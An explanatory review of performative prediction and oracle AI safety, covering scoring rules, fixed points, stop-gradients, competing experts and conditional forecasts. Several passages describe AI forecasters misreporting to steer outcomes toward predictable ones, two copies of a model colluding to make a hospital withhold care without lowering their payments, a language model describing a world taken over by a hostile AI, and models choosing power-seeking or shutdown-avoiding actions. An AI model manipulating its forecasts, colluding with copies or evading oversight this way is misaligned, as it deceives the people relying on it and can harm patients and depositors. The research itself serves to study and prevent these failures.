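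*Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, sometimes failed as well, even without selection among copies. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly defected after earlier defections, when the reward was low, and mostly cooperated after earlier cooperation. This correlation made cooperating wrongly appear to earn more. The result is fragile, because the program always learned to defect unless the researchers started it with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous move.

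They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page raised a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers used the site more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. The system was trained to predict clicks. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. When runs with and without population-based training were compared at the same accuracy, above 60 per cent, the readership and its interests had changed more in the runs with it. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

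The researchers wrote these reactions into the simulation, so some change was bound to happen whichever algorithm they used. They showed that a different training method can increase the change while the stated goal stays the same. This qualifies the sceptical argument, because even if a single training step ignores a system's influence, choosing among trained systems by their results in use can still reward that influence. A company does something similar by hand when it keeps whichever version of its recommendation system performs best with real customers.

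Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the programs between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier sacrifices. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference, perhaps because the copies of the site had developed different readerships that needed different recommendations.

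### Language models that predict their own effects

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a huge collection of text, so its predictions might become self-fulfilling in the same way. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), including Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, examine how to use a very capable model of this kind safely. They treat a prompt as evidence about the world. For example, given a prompt that looks like the first lines of next year's financial news, the model would predict what the rest of that page probably says.

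A capable model might predict that people will read its answer and act on it. Suppose investors ask it for the price of a share in a year. It predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Hubinger and colleagues note that people might help bring about an outcome they all dislike, because anyone who believes the forecast is better off selling.

These researchers worry that even the apparently harmless aim of maximising accuracy would be unsafe, since it favours nearly certain outcomes over good ones. They don't claim that models will generally have this aim. Suppose a bank has two possible correct forecasts of a run, 0.10 and 0.95. Their expected squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0475, so a model that minimised its error would choose 0.95 and probably ruin the bank. As the example of the exaggerating critic showed, such a model may not even keep to correct forecasts under a score that makes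 ordinary forecasters honest. On a larger scale, Hubinger and colleagues observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan whose predicted results looked terrible, but this would favour predictable futures that only look good.

The simplest remedy safety researchers consider is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. The users could commit to letting a random number generator decide whether they read it, and then tell the model that the generator hid the answer. But an unlikely event makes unlikely explanations more credible. Suppose the generator hides one answer in a million, and the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to a hostile AI controlling the generator and always making it hide the answer. Once the model learns that the answer was hidden, a hostile AI is ten times as likely an explanation as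 chance, with a probability of about 91 per cent. The model would then mostly describe a world that a hostile AI has taken over. If the users hid one answer in a hundred instead, the probability would be only 0.1 per cent, but they would lose many more answers.

Other AI systems create another problem, similar to the one with the two counterfactual oracles. Even if nobody reads a model's answer, people may read similar models' predictions of that answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think it is more promising to ask about worlds without powerful AI.

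Another option is to ask only about the past, which a prediction cannot change. Users could ask about the period between the end of the model's training data and its creation, or about an imaginary past. The real period is short, which limits the possible questions. An imaginary past allows more, but the model may stick to the real events in its training data. In either case, the model might also use the fact that it exists and skew its account of the past towards its own creation. A consequence-blind model would avoid all these difficulties, but Hubinger and colleagues don't know how to get one reliably.

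### Predictions about AI in the training data

A self-fulfilling prediction can also come from what people write about AI. Much of the writing on the internet about advanced AI, including fiction and the safety literature itself, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A language model might learn from these texts how an AI behaves, then behave the same way when it has to play the part of an AI assistant.

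Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, the researchers added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or to avoid shutdown.

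The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The remaining questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
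| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which also carried over to situations that the documents had not covered. The evidence that the bad examples did harm is weaker. Guessing would produce 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent may mean little, and the bad examples had no effect on the other questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered the share of harmful choices by 14 and 18 points, which is better evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse.

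Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, in the same way, to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

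Fairly small models made these choices on a written test, and a model may act differently when it controls real tools. The experiment concerns what people write about AI, so it can't settle whether a model's own forecasts would manipulate their readers. But it does show that a prediction can help bring about what it describes without any reward for doing so. The models had only learned to continue the texts about AI, and they gained nothing by making them come true.

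## When honest scoring stops producing honest forecasts

The concert critic maximizes her expected quadratic score by announcing 0.80, even though the true chance of a full house after that announcement is 0.725. A principal might try to make her honest by using a different strictly proper scoring rule or by punishing her for lying. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, examined both ideas for forecasts of a single event.

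In his model of *drift*, the event starts with some probability q, and publishing a forecast p moves it part of the way towards p, to αp + (1 − α)q. With q = 0.70 and α = 0.25, this is the concert's response function. Chan adds an audit with an expected fine that grows with the square of the distance between the report and q. Suppose the critic loses her squared error plus an expected fine of k(p − 0.70)². Her best report is then

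0.70 + 0.1/(1 + 2k).

Her report is 0.80 without audits, 0.733 if k is 1 and 0.705 if k is 10. Chan proved that no fine brings it all the way to 0.70 under any strictly proper score. A tiny exaggeration risks almost no fine, because the fine grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of swaying the audience grows in direct proportion to it. The exception is an event that starts with even odds.

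His own solution pays the expert a flat fee and keeps the audits, so that her report affects only the fine. But the principal must then know the true probability well enough to detect a lie, and if he does, he has little need for the expert. Chan also doubts that anyone could fine an algorithm.

His second model, *reversion*, covers forecasts that make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of an expected winner stay at home. Suppose a candidate has a 0.70 chance before any forecast. Announcing 0.70 lowers this to 0.668, yet Chan counts 0.70 as the honest report. Readers who want to know the candidate's actual chance would do better with a forecast of about 0.675, because the chance after that announcement would match it.

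### Honesty as a fixed point

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define an honest report differently, as one that matches what the expert believes after making it, so that p = f(p). Readers have to act in a world that the forecast has already influenced, and they learn little about it from a report that may be far from f(p). The definition applies to any response function and any number of outcomes.

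The principal in their model doesn't know f. If he did, he could work out the true 0.725 from the critic's 0.80. The principal in a decision market knows more, because he writes the decision rule through which the forecasts take effect.

### Why the best report is almost never honest

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post that became part of the paper, explains the problem by comparing the expert to a trader. The quadratic score gives the critic the same incentives she would have trading shares that pay 1 if the concert sells out. The price starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.25 for each share she buys. That price is her public forecast.

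When the price reaches 0.70, the critic owns 0.8 shares and the chance of a full house is also 0.70. A trader without influence would stop there. But if the critic buys more, she raises the forecast, which raises the chance of a full house and the value of the shares she already owns. She stops at 0.80, where she owns 1.2 shares. At that price, a share costs 0.80 and is worth 0.725, so buying more would lose her 0.075 per share. Each share bought would also raise the chance of a full house by 0.0625, which offsets the loss by adding 1.2 × 0.0625 = 0.075 to the value of her holding.

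Every strictly proper score corresponds to a market of this kind with its own schedule of prices. Let g(p) be the number of shares the expert owns when the price is p, and g′(p) the rate at which she must buy to move the price. If her best report lies between 0 and 1 and the functions are smooth, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The left side is her misstatement. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or if she owns no shares, which under the quadratic score happens only at 0.50.

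Both would be coincidences. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if we draw a smooth response function at random from a distribution that doesn't single out particular values or slopes, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. This assumption excludes forecasts that the public ignores, for which f′ is zero everywhere and the usual theory of scoring rules still holds. The theorem also allows the best report to be very close to an honest one.

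They showed separately that any strictly proper score can reward an incorrect forecast more than the correct one, even when only one correct forecast exists. If the public is so suggestible that the true probability always equals the forecast, then f(p) = p and every forecast is correct, but some other forecast has a higher expected score than 0.70 does. If the public is slightly less suggestible, the true probability always lies a little closer to 0.70 than the forecast does. The only correct forecast is now 0.70, but the expected scores have barely changed, so the other forecast still scores higher.

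### How large the misstatement can be

For several outcomes, the researchers treat a forecast as a list of probabilities and measure its error as the Euclidean distance from the true probabilities. Let L be the most that the true probabilities can move for each unit the forecast moves. Under the quadratic score, the error of the best report is at most L times its distance from the forecast that gives every outcome the same probability.

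In the concert example, L is 0.25. The report (0.80, 0.20) is 0.424 away from (0.50, 0.50), so the bound is 0.106. The distance from the report to the truth, (0.725, 0.275), is also 0.106, so the critic exaggerates as much as the bound allows.

Before seeing a report, the principal must allow for the most extreme one, which gives one outcome a probability of 1. With two outcomes, the error in the stated probability is then at most L/2, or 0.125 for a public like the concert's. The error reaches this limit for a more popular concert, whose only correct forecast is 0.83. The critic announces that it will certainly sell out, and the true chance is then 0.875.

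If L is below 1, the distance between the best report and the fixed point is at most the first bound divided by 1 − L. For the concert, this second bound is 0.141, which is again exact. As L approaches 1, the second bound becomes too large to be useful. Suppose f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.80, and f(p) = 0.80 for higher ones. The only fixed point is 0.80, but the expert does best by announcing 0. The true probability is then 0.024, so her report is only 0.024 from the truth but 0.80 from the fixed point.

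### Two outcomes: small errors at a high price

The choice of score makes a large difference to the concert forecast.

| Scoring rule | Best-scoring report | True chance after the report | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm's rule | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Quadratic | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| Logarithmic | 0.772 | 0.718 | 0.054 |
| Exponential, K = 25 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.010 |

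A stake in success made Othman and Sandholm's adviser recommend the better television show, but it makes the critic exaggerate as much as she can. The logarithmic score has the advantage of never rewarding a claim of certainty about an uncertain event, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

The *exponential* rule in the last row sets g(p) = e^(Kp), where the principal chooses K. To move the price, the expert must then buy shares at a rate of K times her current holding, so g(p)/g′(p) equals 1/K at every price. Her misstatement is at most L/K, so the principal can make it as small as he likes by raising K, provided he knows an upper limit on her influence.

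But the stakes now depend heavily on the true chance. With K at 25, a misstatement of a given size lowers the expert's expected score about 22,000 (e^10) times as much when the true chance is 0.7 as when it is 0.3. To reduce the maximum error from 0.01 to 0.001, the principal would need K = 250, and the ratio would have 44 digits. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained with such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

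They proved that every score with this guarantee has the same defect. To keep the error below ε, g′(p) must be at least about L/ε times g(p), so g must grow at least exponentially. The principal can reduce the problem by making the stakes lowest at 0.5 and raising them in both directions. With the same limit of 0.01 on the error, a small misstatement at 0.7 would then be penalized about 74 times as heavily as one at 0.5. The growth is still exponential, so a stricter limit soon makes the ratio impractically large again.

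### Three outcomes: no score is good enough

With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes can't make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose three films compete for a prize. The favourite has a 0.50 chance and its two rivals have 0.25 each. If a forecast puts one rival ahead of the other, some supporters of the trailing rival give up, which helps the favourite. For every 10 percentage points between the rivals in the forecast, the favourite's chance rises by 2.5 points and each rival's falls by 1.25.

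Under the quadratic score, the expert scores best by announcing chances of 54, 31 and 15 per cent, although the true chances are 54, 23 and 23. She is right about the favourite but reports a false difference between its two rivals, because announcing that difference makes the result easier to predict.

The principal might try to punish this lie more heavily. With three outcomes, an honest expert's expected scores form a surface over a triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines like those on a map of a hill. The expert gains by moving the truth uphill, while her misstatement runs sideways along a contour. Making the whole surface steeper increases the gain and the penalty together. The penalty grows faster than the gain only if the contour bends more sharply.

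A contour that encloses a large part of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every strictly proper score has a contour with a fairly straight stretch, and constructed a response function that exploits it. The smallest error the principal can guarantee therefore shrinks only in proportion to the expert's influence.

The error their proof establishes is small, about 0.003 with the same influence as in the concert example. The theorem rules out a perfect solution for three outcomes, but a good score might still keep errors tolerable. Two later papers, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead have the forecaster give a separate forecast for each action the principal might take.

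### Errors in simulated worlds

To see how large the errors typically are, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes. Each function assigned a random distribution to each outcome. If the expert declared one outcome certain, the true probabilities were those of the distribution assigned to it. If the expert spread probability over several outcomes, the true probabilities were the average of their distributions, weighted by the forecast. A computer searched for the best report under the quadratic score, and 948 runs finished within the two-minute limit.

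| Euclidean distance from the best report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An error of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount. The general bound, which uses only L, was far too high here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. The version that also uses the expert's report was only 0.06 too high.

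The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the expert's influence (0.31). This fits the comparison with a trader, who gains more from moving the price when she owns more shares.

These averages describe random functions, and the researchers don't present them as estimates for any real audience. The influence was also strong, since their fitted line implies an average L of about 0.56, more than twice the value for the concert. Forecasts that sway their audience less would presumably have smaller errors.

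### When an honest forecast ruins the bank

Even an honest forecast can do harm, as in the bank-run example, where announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all prove correct. A strictly proper score gives the newspaper's AI system a reason to prefer some of these honest forecasts to others. An honest expert's expected score is a strictly convex function of the probability, so a fixed point between two others never has the highest expected score. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both earn 0.82 on average, while 0.6 earns only 0.52. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that any score that treats both outcomes alike favours the most extreme fixed point, which makes the outcome more predictable.

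If the system is also allowed to report dishonestly, it can raise its expected score from 0.82 to 0.892 by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement raises the true probability of a run to 0.946. The score does not include the effect on the bank's depositors.

A principal who wants the bank to survive could use a score that favours survival. If he applies Othman and Sandholm's rule to survival, an honest forecast of a 0.1 chance of a run earns 0.81, and an honest forecast of 0.9 earns only 0.01. The system's best report is then about 0.02, while the true chance of a run is about 0.08. The system now understates the danger, but the bank is much safer. The principal has to know in advance which outcome is good. This is easy for a bank run but may be hard for the broad questions people would ask a powerful oracle.

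### Training that ignores its own influence

All these errors arise because the expert considers how her report will change the outcome when she chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues examined methods that instead hold the true probability fixed while choosing the report. Any strictly proper score then favours reporting that probability, so the process can settle only on an honest forecast, where p = f(p). Researchers in performative prediction call these forecasts stable.

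Repeated retraining works this way, as does a *stop-gradient*. Training normally adjusts a system by calculating how a small change in each part would affect the score. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant in this calculation, even though it may really change. Applied to f(p), it reduces the slope of the expected score to

g′(p) × (f(p) − p),

which is zero only at a fixed point, as long as g′(p) is positive. The missing term, f′(p) × g(p), is the reward for influence, which ordinary training on observed outcomes also ignores.

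Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast to match the oracle's beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. If the forecast is not a fixed point, at least one part can do better by changing its choice. The parts must move at the same time, because a forecasting part that moves first and takes the other's response into account will exaggerate like the critic.

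Small training steps can also reach a fixed point where full retraining fails. If the public reacts against the forecast, with f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining never settles, but small steps move the forecast from 0.80 towards 0.50 and stop there. Treutlein and Hudson proved that if the slope of f at a fixed point is below 1, sufficiently small steps lead to that point from any forecast near it. In the bank example, the slope is below 1 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.6 it is 1.225, so training moves the forecast away from that point.

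*No-regret learning*, a standard approach to repeated decisions, compares a forecaster's total score with what she could have scored. Here we compare her with a rival who knows the true probability of each outcome and forecasts the same events without influencing them. If the critic always announces 0.80, her rival announces 0.725 for the same concerts and scores 0.011 more on each, so the critic's regret, the total gap between their scores, keeps growing. If she announces 0.70, the rival can't beat her. Oesterheld and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that average regret shrinks to zero exactly when average forecasting error does.

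This result depends on how we define regret. Other researchers on performative prediction compare the forecaster's score with the score she would have received if she had announced a different forecast and it had influenced the outcomes. By that standard, the critic regrets announcing 0.70, because she would have scored 0.01 more per concert by announcing 0.80.

Markets can also produce nearly honest forecasts if every trader is small. In the paper's simplified market, each trader submits one forecast, and the public reacts to an average weighted by the traders' wealth. A trader's incentive to misstate shrinks with her weight, as it did for competing critics. One large trader can still distort the result. Suppose she has half the weight in a market on the concert, and a crowd of tiny traders shares the rest. She announces 0.734 and they announce 0.705, so the market shows 0.720. The true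 chance is 0.705, so the tiny traders are more accurate than the market. But if the public followed them instead, they would gain influence too.

None of these methods protects the bank, because any of them can settle on 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson still consider them safer than an oracle that deliberately chooses between fixed points, because under these methods the choice serves no goal of the oracle's. They think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it cannot influence. They also warn that a system can bypass a stop-gradient if developers select among training methods by total score, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

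### What the expert has to believe

The theorems about best-scoring reports assume an expert who has definite beliefs, knows how each possible report would change those beliefs, and chooses the report with the highest expected score. The paper doesn't show that any existing AI system reasons this way.

The response function in these theorems describes how the expert believes outcomes respond to her forecasts, and she may be wrong. If a critic wrongly believes that her forecasts have no influence, her report can be a fixed point of the response function she believes in but not of the actual one, just as the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.65 was too low once published.

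A critic with no readers may make the opposite mistake and believe she has the influence described by f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, when the chance of a full house is 0.70 whatever she says. She will then announce 0.80, believing that this raises the chance to 0.725. Believing she has influence is therefore enough to give an expert a reason to exaggerate.

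## Two repairs built on more than one literature

The methods in the last section all elicit a single forecast of what will happen. A principal who acts on forecasts could instead ask what would happen under each action, as in a decision market. Two papers from 2025 use these conditional forecasts to counter performativity, and each adds a safeguard to keep experts from steering the decision.

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 theorems, gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk with ordinary care and a 20 per cent risk with extra care. As in the Covid example, no single forecast is correct and retraining never converges. A forecaster who minimised her expected squared error would announce exactly 70 per cent, the closest she can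 get to 90 without triggering the extra care, and 90 per cent of these patients would die.

Asking for two forecasts, one for each level of care, removes this problem but brings back the one from decision markets. Suppose the patients' risk is 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it. Under the quadratic score, an expert who forecasts honestly expects to score 0.68 if they get extra care and 0.82 if they don't, because the 90 per cent risk is easier to predict. She can raise her expected score to 0.82 by claiming that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, so that the hospital withholds it.

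### Two experts who compete

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score can prevent this with a single expert. Their asymmetric rule can, but it requires specifying which outcome is good. That is easy when the outcomes are survival and death, but with thousands of possible outcomes the principal would have to value them all in advance. Hudson wants to avoid this because writing down everything people value is a well-known difficulty in AI safety.

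Hudson's hospital asks two experts, A and B, for both forecasts and pays each of them her own score minus the other's. Let p_A and p_B be their forecasts for the treatment that the patients actually receive, and q the true risk. Under the quadratic score, A's own score has an expected value of q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p_A − q)², and B's has the same first two terms. Those terms cancel, so A expects to receive

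2(p_B − q)² − 2(p_A − q)².

The cancelled terms rewarded a lone expert for steering towards a predictable treatment. Steering may still make A's task easier, but it makes B's easier by the same amount.

The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, the hospital is optimistic. It uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment, then picks the treatment that looks better. The table shows what A receives under different reports. B always receives the opposite amount.

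| A's forecast risk (extra care, ordinary care) | B's forecast risk | Care given | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Extra | 0 |
| 95%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Extra | −1.125 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 90% | Ordinary | −1.28 |
| 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% | Ordinary | 0 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% | Ordinary | 0 |

A can't earn more than zero against an honest B, whichever treatment the hospital chooses. In the last two rows both experts tell the same lie and neither loses by it, but these pairs of reports are unstable. If both say that extra care is deadly, either can gain 1.125 by telling the truth, because the hospital will believe the more favourable forecast and provide the care. If both say that ordinary care is safe, either can gain 1.28 by correcting her forecast to 90 per cent while the other's lie keeps ordinary care in use. Hudson proved that whenever neither expert can gain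 by changing her own report, the principal takes the best action and both experts forecast its result correctly.

The experts even have some reason to be accurate about the action that the principal rejects. Suppose the hospital's two drugs have death risks of 20 and 25 per cent. If A put the second drug's risk at 90 per cent, B could put it at just under 20. The hospital would then use the second drug, and B's forecast would be about 5 points off while A's would be 65 points off. To guard against this, A must keep her forecast for the second drug within 5 points of the truth, whereas a lone expert could say anything about it.

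If a hospital doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast every time, it can average the forecasts when there are two experts, under a standard assumption about its preferences. With three, averaging can fail. Suppose all three put the first drug's risk at 90 per cent and correctly put the second's at 25 per cent. Even if one of them reported 0 for the first drug and 100 for the second, the averages would be 60 and 50, and the hospital would still choose the second. Two of them together could change the decision and profit at the third's expense. The *Joint Scoring Rules* preprint of December 2024 shows that averaging works for any number of experts if groups can cooperate in this way, or if the decision-maker occasionally leaves a randomly chosen expert out of the average.

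Hudson also proved that only one kind of symmetric score works whatever the principal prefers. Each expert's payment must be her own score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary training to produce these incentives by accident.

### Long lists and random choices

A conditional forecast can still influence its own outcome if the actions it covers are described vaguely. If a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant, the forecast may still affect what she orders there. Describing every action in detail solves this but may produce an enormous list.

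The principal can search such a list by halving it. She asks the experts what would happen if she chose from the first half and what would happen if she chose from the second, and they know she will split the winning half the same way. The final comparison is between two single actions, where the experts have reason to be honest. They can work backwards from there and judge each half by its best action. A list of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons.

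The principal can also take a shortcut. She first pays an expert to predict which action she will choose, and then compares that action with all the others as a group. If the expert names anything except the best action, the comparison favours the group and the prediction fails. Only a prediction of the best action makes itself true, so self-fulfilment is useful here.

Sometimes the principal also wants reliable forecasts for actions she doesn't take, for example to train another AI system on predicted results. In a decision market, this required every action to have some chance of being chosen. With competing experts, she needs to randomise only among actions she would accept if she knew the truth. The hospital could give one patient in twenty the second drug, never withhold treatment, and get honest forecasts for both drugs. It would not have to scale up the payments for the rarer choice.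 The theorem does restrict the decision rule, for instance by requiring that a more favourable forecast for a drug never cause the hospital to rule that drug out.

Another of Hudson's rules needs no randomness. If the experts disagree about any action, the principal always takes one on which they disagree. This makes the experts honest about everything, but only if they never make mistakes. Even tiny errors in their reports would determine which action the principal takes.

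### A test in simulation

Hudson trained neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences was most likely to take the actions whose forecasts it liked best. The networks were trained on the logarithmic score. Hudson deliberately let the training take account of how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so it directly rewarded the networks for steering that choice.

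One group of networks was trained this way without competition. A second group competed against frozen copies of themselves that made identical forecasts. In a third group, each network made two competing forecasts, which differed slightly because a technique called dropout switched off random parts of the network.

The networks without competition became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. In both competing groups, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results kept rising. These differences are statistically significant. The paper plots them, but the text doesn't give their sizes.

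A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer, and compared competition with a stop-gradient on the principal's choice. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as the stop-gradient, because under the payment formula a change of action affects A only through the gap between the two scores, and identical forecasts have no gap. The dropout version removed steering faster and more completely than the stop-gradient. Hudson speculates that when two forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains from having its action tested, so actions that the network's forecasts had discouraged are chosen again.

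The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score or added more competitors. They show that competition removes an incentive the experimenter built into training. A stop-gradient is a simpler way to remove it when developers fully control training. Competition should matter more for a system that deliberately chooses whichever report will score best, but these networks were too simple to test that.

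### Shared knowledge and collusion

The theorems assume that both experts know the true probabilities. In the example of the two drugs, with risks of 20 and 25 per cent, B might wrongly believe that the second drug has an 80 per cent risk. If A is honest, the hospital uses the first drug and neither expert earns anything. If A claims that the second drug's risk is 19 per cent, the hospital uses the second drug, and A expects to earn 2(0.55)² − 2(0.06)², or about 0.60. This is the same manipulation as the overpricing in Othman and Sandholm's decision market, except that A exploits B's mistake instead of a wrong price.

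In a closing report on Manifund, a website through which the project was funded, Hudson writes that the work delivered every hoped-for result except one on private information, and doubts that this problem can be solved without unrealistic assumptions. Differences in information did no harm in the simulation, but that is little reassurance about an expert who is 55 points off.

Hudson's practical answer is to use two versions of one model, which know the same things and cost little more than one. But this makes it less safe to assume that the experts don't collude. Because their payments always add up to zero, A and B neither gain nor lose as a pair by lying together. If both tell the same lie, each still receives zero, so A's only reason to tell the truth is the chance to gain at B's expense. An AI system that expects its copy to do exactly what it does won't expect that gain. If both copies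 wanted the hospital to withhold care for some reason of their own, they could bring that about without reducing their payments. Two unrelated models would find it harder to coordinate, but they would also know different things.

### Forecasts that take the treatment as given

*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, a paper on statistical predictions that guide decisions, describes how a forecast can mislead if it leaves out the treatment. The paper explains that a seemingly accurate forecast of low risk for a pneumonia patient may lead a hospital to give the patient too little care. In the intensive care example, if every patient of the type received extra care, the records would show a 20 per cent risk. If a hospital concluded from this that the patients didn't need the care and withheld it, 90 per cent of them would die.

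*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, shows when conditioning on something like the treatment makes a correct forecast possible. The treatment *separates* the forecast from the outcome if the forecast makes no further difference to a patient's risk once we know which treatment the patient received. The forecasts of 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it are then correct whatever the hospital does with them. In the Covid example, the forecaster can similarly say that a surge is certain if the government does nothing and will not happen if it acts, and both statements stay true after publication.

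Separation can fail in two less obvious ways. Nurses might watch patients with alarming forecasts more closely, whatever their treatment, and save some of them. The forecast would then have to specify the level of attention as well as the treatment. Doctors might also give extra care both to patients with alarming forecasts and to anyone who looks gravely ill. A patient who received extra care despite a reassuring forecast must have looked ill, so the risk among patients who received it would again depend on the forecast. The first problem also arises in lending if a lender forecasts default at each interest rate but other lenders can see the forecast and refuse credit because of it.

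Boeken and colleagues proved that a forecaster who knows only which variables can influence which can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if separation holds, meaning that the treatment blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a route remains open, people might respond to the forecast in a way that makes every forecast wrong. A correct forecast can still exist in that case, as it does for the concert, where 0.70 is correct without conditioning on anything.

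### Why ordinary scores still fail

The lie about extra care showed that an expert may have no reason to give a correct forecast even when one exists. In that example the expert at least told the truth about the treatment that patients received. Boeken and colleagues proved that under some decision rules the expert may not be truthful even about the option that is chosen. For example, the drama has a 0.5 chance of success and the quiz has a 0.25 chance, and the channel airs the quiz only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the drama and at least 0.4 for the quiz. If the expert is honest, the drama airs and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she reports 0.4 for both, the quiz airs and her expected squared error is 0.21, although both forecasts are wrong.

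Random choice alone doesn't help. If the channel ignores the forecasts and picks a show at random a third of the time, the honest report has an expected error of about 0.24 and the false report about 0.22. The theorem covers principals who might respond to forecasts in any way, including by rules like this one that no sensible channel would use. The paper's two solutions each narrow the problem, one by assuming a sensible decision and the other by using more data.

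### Paying for the result, with a bonus for accuracy

If the principal always takes the action with the highest expected benefit according to the forecasts, he can pay the expert that benefit, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a bonus for accuracy. The first part gives her a reason to direct him to the best action, and the bonus gives her a reason to forecast its result correctly. The bonus must be small enough that she doesn't prefer a worse action because its result is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues proved that this holds if the maximum bonus is less than the gap in expected benefit between any two actions.

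Suppose one treatment has ten equally likely results, worth 0.6 on average, and another always has one result, worth 0.5. If the principal offers a bonus of up to 0.5, based on the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest expert expects a total of 0.875 from the better treatment and 1.00 from the predictable one, counting both the treatment's value and her bonus. She will therefore steer him to the worse treatment. If the maximum bonus is 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 gap between the treatments, she expects about 0.65 and 0.59, so her interests match his, but she has less than a fifth of the incentive to get the details of her forecast right.

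The limit can be unnecessary when there are only two outcomes. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the bonus be 1 minus the squared error. If the chance of survival is q, an honest expert expects a total payment of q + 1 − q(1 − q), which equals 1 + q². This payment rule is Othman and Sandholm's with 1 added to every payment, and it works however close the two treatments are.

### Subtracting what nobody could predict

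The other solution removes the reward for choosing something predictable by correcting the score itself. If the true risk is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the expert's mistake. The second is the error that would remain even with a perfect forecast, and it is the part she can reduce by steering. The principal wants to subtract it but doesn't know q. Boeken and colleagues showed that he can estimate it if he sees the outcomes of at least two cases with the same forecast and treatment.

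For two patients, their formula comes down to multiplying the two errors. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives. The penalty is

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

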